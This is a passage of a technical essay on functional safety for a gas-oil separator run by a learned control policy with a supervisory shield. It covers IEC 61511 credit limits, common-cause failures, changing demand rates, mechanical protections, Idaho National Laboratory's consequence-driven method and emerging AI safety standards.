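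Goteti (2020), in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, a set of Honeywell training slides, works through a pressure vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and can withstand 5. Its pressure controller fails once in ten years, and the company tolerates one fatal accident in 100,000 years, so the protections need a combined factor of 10,000. A relief valve that opens at 4 bar supplies 100. A new safety function, which has its own transmitter and closes its own valve at 3.75 bar, supplies the other 100:

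0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year.

The hazard study had also proposed a high-pressure alarm, but the alarm would be part of the same controller whose failure starts the accident. Goteti's final calculation leaves it out. In his typical values, a control loop or an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of 10, and a relief valve reduces it by a factor of 100. A person under stress has a failure probability between 0.5 and 1, and so gets almost no credit.

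The calculation assumes that the controller, the relief valve and the safety function fail independently.

### What an owner may claim for the shield

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction an owner may claim for protections inside a control system that was not built to the standard's requirements. Clause 9.3.2 caps the risk reduction factor of each protection at 10, and clause 9.3.4 limits how many protections may count in one accident scenario. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* summarises the second limit as one protection if the control system also starts the scenario, and two if something else does.

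Kenexis illustrates the limit with a fired heater, where a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system regulates the flow, sounds an alarm when the tubes get hot, and can turn the flame down to a minimum. If a pump fails, both the alarm and the minimum-flame function may count as safeguards. If the flow controller fails, only one may count, and it probably has to be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

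Clause 9.3.5 requires each of these protections to be independent enough of the initiating event and of the others to achieve its claimed factor. The notes to the clause list parts to examine, including processors, input and output modules, engineering tools and bypass tools, and rule out counting a hot backup controller as an independent layer. Under Kenexis's rule of thumb, two control-system layers may share the processor but need separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices. The owner must also document and test each credited layer, protect it from tampering and control changes to it.

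A shield not built to the standard would fall under these rules. The policy is not a traditional control loop, but its commands pass through the control system, so an assessor would probably treat its errors as control-system failures.

| What makes the level fall | Control-system protections that may count | Can the shield be one? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy opens the valve too far | One | Yes, if its own transmitter and output still work |
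| A transmitter that both read freezes | One | No |
| The outlet valve sticks open | One | No, because the shield closes that valve |
| The inflow from the wells stops | Two | Yes, alongside a separate operator alarm |

Even the two favourable answers are debatable, because the shield closes the same valve that the policy moves. This breaks Kenexis's rule of thumb about final devices, and a strict assessor may give the shield no credit.

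The ceiling applies no matter how good the shield is. The opening example gave the shield a failure probability of 0.01, but an owner who follows clause 9.3.2 has to enter 0.1. Giving up credit for the shield therefore raises the calculated risk by at most a factor of 10.

The two-layer rule dates from the standard's 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still sells as current, with a 2017 amendment. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020) says the revision had to deal with a growing tendency to share automation systems between several safety functions. Kenexis's Ed Marszal, who sits on the American committee for the standard, says allowing only one control-system item per scenario would have been too restrictive. In his fault-tree calculations, two layers that share only a processor can still reach a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000.

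### A pair that cannot reach 1,000

If a shield with a risk reduction factor of 10 and a safety system with a factor of 100 fail independently, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands, for a combined factor of 1,000. But if both read the same level transmitter, and it is stuck at a high reading on one demand in a hundred, neither acts on those demands. The pair then fails on at least 1 per cent of demands, so the combined factor cannot exceed 100, however reliable their other parts are.

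In the next table, the two layers' overall failure probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.01, and only the part that comes from the shared transmitter changes.

| Chance that the shared transmitter is stuck | Chance that both layers fail | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | about 530 |
| 0.005 | 0.0055 | about 180 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

In the last row, all of the safety system's failures come from the transmitter, so the shield adds nothing to it. Even a transmitter ten times as reliable reduces the pair's factor by almost half. Self-tests only partly reduce the problem. Goteti's safety function shuts its valve if its transmitter reports a fault that nobody repairs in time, but a frozen transmitter reports no fault.

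This example supports the fourth view in one respect. An owner who gives the shield no credit claims 100 for the safety system alone, which is correct in every row. Sharing between the shield and the safety system makes a calculation wrong only if it credits both.

The fourth view fails when the policy and the safety system share components. If both read the same transmitter and it freezes, the policy opens the valve and the trip does not act, so the safety system provides no protection against that event (a factor of 1).

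### When the policy changes the demands

Suppose the original study of the separator assumed one demand every ten years, because the conventional level controller failed about that often. With a safety system that reduced the accident rate by a factor of 100, that gave 0.001 accidents a year. If a learned policy replaces that controller and creates one demand a year, the rate with the same safety system rises to 0.01, which no longer meets the target.

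Simple multiplication also becomes less accurate as demands become more frequent. Each failure of the safety system can lead to at most one accident, at the first demand after the failure, so the accident rate can't exceed the rate at which the safety system fails. The table below assumes that the safety system fails unnoticed once in 50 years, which with yearly tests gives the factor of 100.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year by multiplication | Accidents a year, corrected | Corrected, with monthly tests |
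|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0064 |

At ten demands a year, multiplication overstates the risk more than fivefold, but the true risk is still eighteen times the original. Monthly tests now cut the risk less than threefold, compared with twelvefold in the first row. To account for this change, the standards rate a safety function that faces more than about one demand a year by how often it fails dangerously, rather than by its probability of failure on demand.

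A policy can also make each demand on the safety system harder to meet. Suppose the separator's shutdown valve takes 60 seconds to close, and its designer assumed that the conventional controller would never open the outlet valve beyond half. At half opening, with the inflow stopped and a two-second delay, the level drops 16 cm after the trip at 30 cm, leaving 14 cm of liquid. But the policy sometimes opens the outlet valve fully. The level then falls twice as fast and reaches the outlet about 15 seconds before the shutdown valve has closed, so gas escapes even though the safety system works as specified.

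The original hazard study may have missed some demands on the safety system. A team that considered only single-loop failures would have asked what happens if the level controller or the pressure controller fails on its own. A policy that moves several valves can raise the pressure and drain the vessel at the same time. The level and pressure safety functions may each be adequate for its own limit, but the level trip has less time to act at the higher pressure.

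IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the real demand rate with the assumed one. If the true rate were one demand in ten years, only about one plant in 200 would see two demands in the first year by chance, so two demands are good evidence that the policy has changed something. The safety system's trip record is not enough, though, because if the shield catches most of the policy's errors, the record stays clean while the policy gets worse. Under the fourth view, an owner who gives the shield no credit must still count its interventions and use a simulator to find out which of them would have reached 30 cm.

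### Protection that cannot be reprogrammed

Some protections contain no software. In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc against an opening, and the disc lifts when the pressure is high enough to overcome the spring. A traditional overspeed trip on a steam turbine has a bolt held in the rotating shaft by a spring. If the shaft turns too fast, the bolt moves outward and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam. A hardwired relay, such as one operated by the float switch described earlier, only opens or closes a circuit.

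None of these reads the policy's transmitter, runs on its computer or accepts a program from a laptop, so an adversary has to go to the device with tools to tamper with it. However, a device's name doesn't guarantee this independence. The relief valves at Natanz took their settings from a programmable controller.

For the separator, the obvious candidate is a relief valve on the downstream tank. It works without measuring the liquid level. If gas enters the tank for any reason, the pressure lifts the valve's disc and the gas leaves through a pipe to a flare. But the valve can still fail from the same cause as the layers above it. Kenexis quotes a note in IEC 61511 that the material that plugs a safety system's sensors may also plug a relief valve, and wax in the separator could do both.

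### Where Idaho National Laboratory would place it

Mechanical devices cost money and need maintenance, so an owner cannot put one on every pipe. Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering to decide where these devices matter most. The method starts with the damage an owner could not accept and assumes that a capable adversary will get into the network. Its four phases would apply to the separator as follows.

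1. **Choose the consequences.** Managers and engineers rank the events that would do the most harm. A burst tank qualifies, while an hour of lost production does not.
2. **Map the dependencies.** They list everything that can affect those events, including suppliers, laptops, set points and maintenance contracts.
3. **Plan the attack.** They work out how an adversary would cause the event, what information the attack would need and where the paths to it meet.
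4. **Choose the protection.** They look first for an engineering change that makes the consequence impossible or much smaller, and then for ways to detect the attack.

In phase three, separate paths lead through the level transmitter, the policy's computer and the engineering workstation. All three end with gas flowing into the tank, so a relief valve on the tank covers them, along with any undiscovered path that ends the same way.

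In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory gave the example of a hardwired vibration sensor with no software, which can slow or stop a machine that has received digital commands that would destroy it. The sensor reacts to the shaking that must occur before that kind of damage, so it works the same way whether the commands were malicious or mistaken.

The method is better suited to analyzing a compromise than layer-of-protection analysis is, because it doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks occur. But it covers fewer events, since a company works through only its worst few, and the result depends on how well the company's staff can imagine an attack.

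### What mechanical protection misses

The accident in the separator example happened at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland on 22 March 1987. A vessel in the hydrocracker, which breaks down heavy oil at high pressure, lost its liquid, and gas broke through an open valve into a low-pressure separator. The separator exploded and killed a worker. The British safety regulator found that somebody had disconnected the automatic low-level trip several years earlier. The separator had pressure relief, but its designers had sized it for a fire around the vessel, not for gas arriving from upstream. The operators distrusted the main level instrument and relied on a chart recorder, whose offset made the level look normal.

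An analyst working from the drawings could have credited the trip and the relief valve with risk reduction factors of 100 each, or 10,000 together, but their actual combined factor against gas blow-by was close to 1. Sizing matters with a learned controller because an owner may fit a larger outlet valve to give the policy more room to act. A valve that passes a quarter more liquid will also pass more gas, so the required size of the downstream relief valve then needs recalculating.

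Poor maintenance can disable a device that no adversary can reach. Relief valves corrode shut, and overspeed bolts stick. Testing a bolt properly means running the turbine above its normal speed, which is dangerous. In 2011, a turbine at South Africa's Duvha power station was destroyed during an overspeed test. Partly for such reasons, many turbine owners have replaced the bolt with electronic trips, which are easier to test but reintroduce software.

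A mechanical device also limits only one physical quantity. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breaker so that it reconnected out of step with the grid. An overspeed trip would not have helped, because the generator broke at close to its normal speed. Relief systems are similarly limited, because several valves usually share one flare pipe, which designers size only for the combinations of openings they consider credible. A policy that controls ten vessels, or an adversary who controls the policy, may produce a combination that nobody considered.

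Some hazards have no simple physical limit. A power grid can become unstable even when every line current and voltage is within its permitted range. Relays that measure frequency locally can disconnect customers without a central computer, but they act after the disturbance has begun and may be too late to stop the grid from splitting.

Water treatment has the opposite problem, since the harm can build up over months. A small dosing tank that holds one day's supply of a chemical limits how much can enter the water, but a pump that empties it in two hours gives the water treated in that time twelve times the normal dose. If a policy instead adds 10 per cent too much every day, the tank runs out a little earlier but doesn't prevent the overdose. Staff who take samples by hand and test them away from the control system are better protection against this slow harm, even though their results arrive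 late.

### What the standards say about AI

Existing safety standards offer little guidance on using a learned controller alongside a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The separator belongs in the last group. The report also introduces usage levels based on AI's final impact on the system, and it covers supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, which is roughly what a shield does. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements.

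TR 5469 also warns that the behaviour of a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The warning is about safety functions, but retraining the separator's policy gradually shifts the demand rate in the same way.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in several parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers how security threats affect safety only in general terms. The series is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

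IEC 61508, the general standard, is close to its first new edition since 2010. IEC registered the final text of part 2 in May 2026, and voting on part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new part 1 clarifies how the standard applies to AI, which it sorts into technology classes. Under the 2025 draft, the standard applies directly to class I, but to class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the final text keeps this wording, applying the standard to class II will depend on a specification that is still incomplete. The provision does not mention class III, though the draft allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs class III software.

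Other changes concern shared parts more directly. IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to part 2. In part 3, IEC (2026) adds requirements for offline support tools, which include programming software on an engineering workstation. Security remains mostly outside the standard. Engineers must consider malicious acts in the hazard and risk analysis, but the standard refers them to IEC 62443 for the rest.

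### When the fourth view holds

Suppose the separator's owner tolerates one burst tank in 10,000 years and expects the policy to cause one demand a year without the shield. The remaining layers must together reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. A safety system and a relief valve that each reduce it by a factor of 100 are enough if they fail independently. The safety system needs a level instrument that the policy doesn't read and a shutdown valve fast enough for a fully open outlet. The relief valve must be able to pass all the gas that outlet can deliver. Under these conditions, the owner can treat the shield as a way of avoiding shutdowns, and the parts it shares with the policy affect production but not the safety case.

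The margin is small. At ten demands a year, multiplying the safety system's corrected rate of 0.018 by the relief valve's 0.01 chance of failure gives 0.00018 burst tanks a year, nearly twice the target. Without the relief valve, one demand a year gives 0.0074, about 74 times the target. The owner then needs a far better safety system or must claim credit for the shield, which clause 9.3.2 limits to a factor of 10.

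The fourth view holds against an adversary only if control of the policy gives no access to the safety system. That separation failed at Petro Rabigh. If one laptop can change both systems, the relief valve is the last layer of protection, and the adversary can wait until technicians remove it for testing. There may be no equivalent of a relief valve for grid stability or slow contamination. The shield is then part of the protection whether or not the owner counts it as a protection layer, so every part it shares with the policy matters again.
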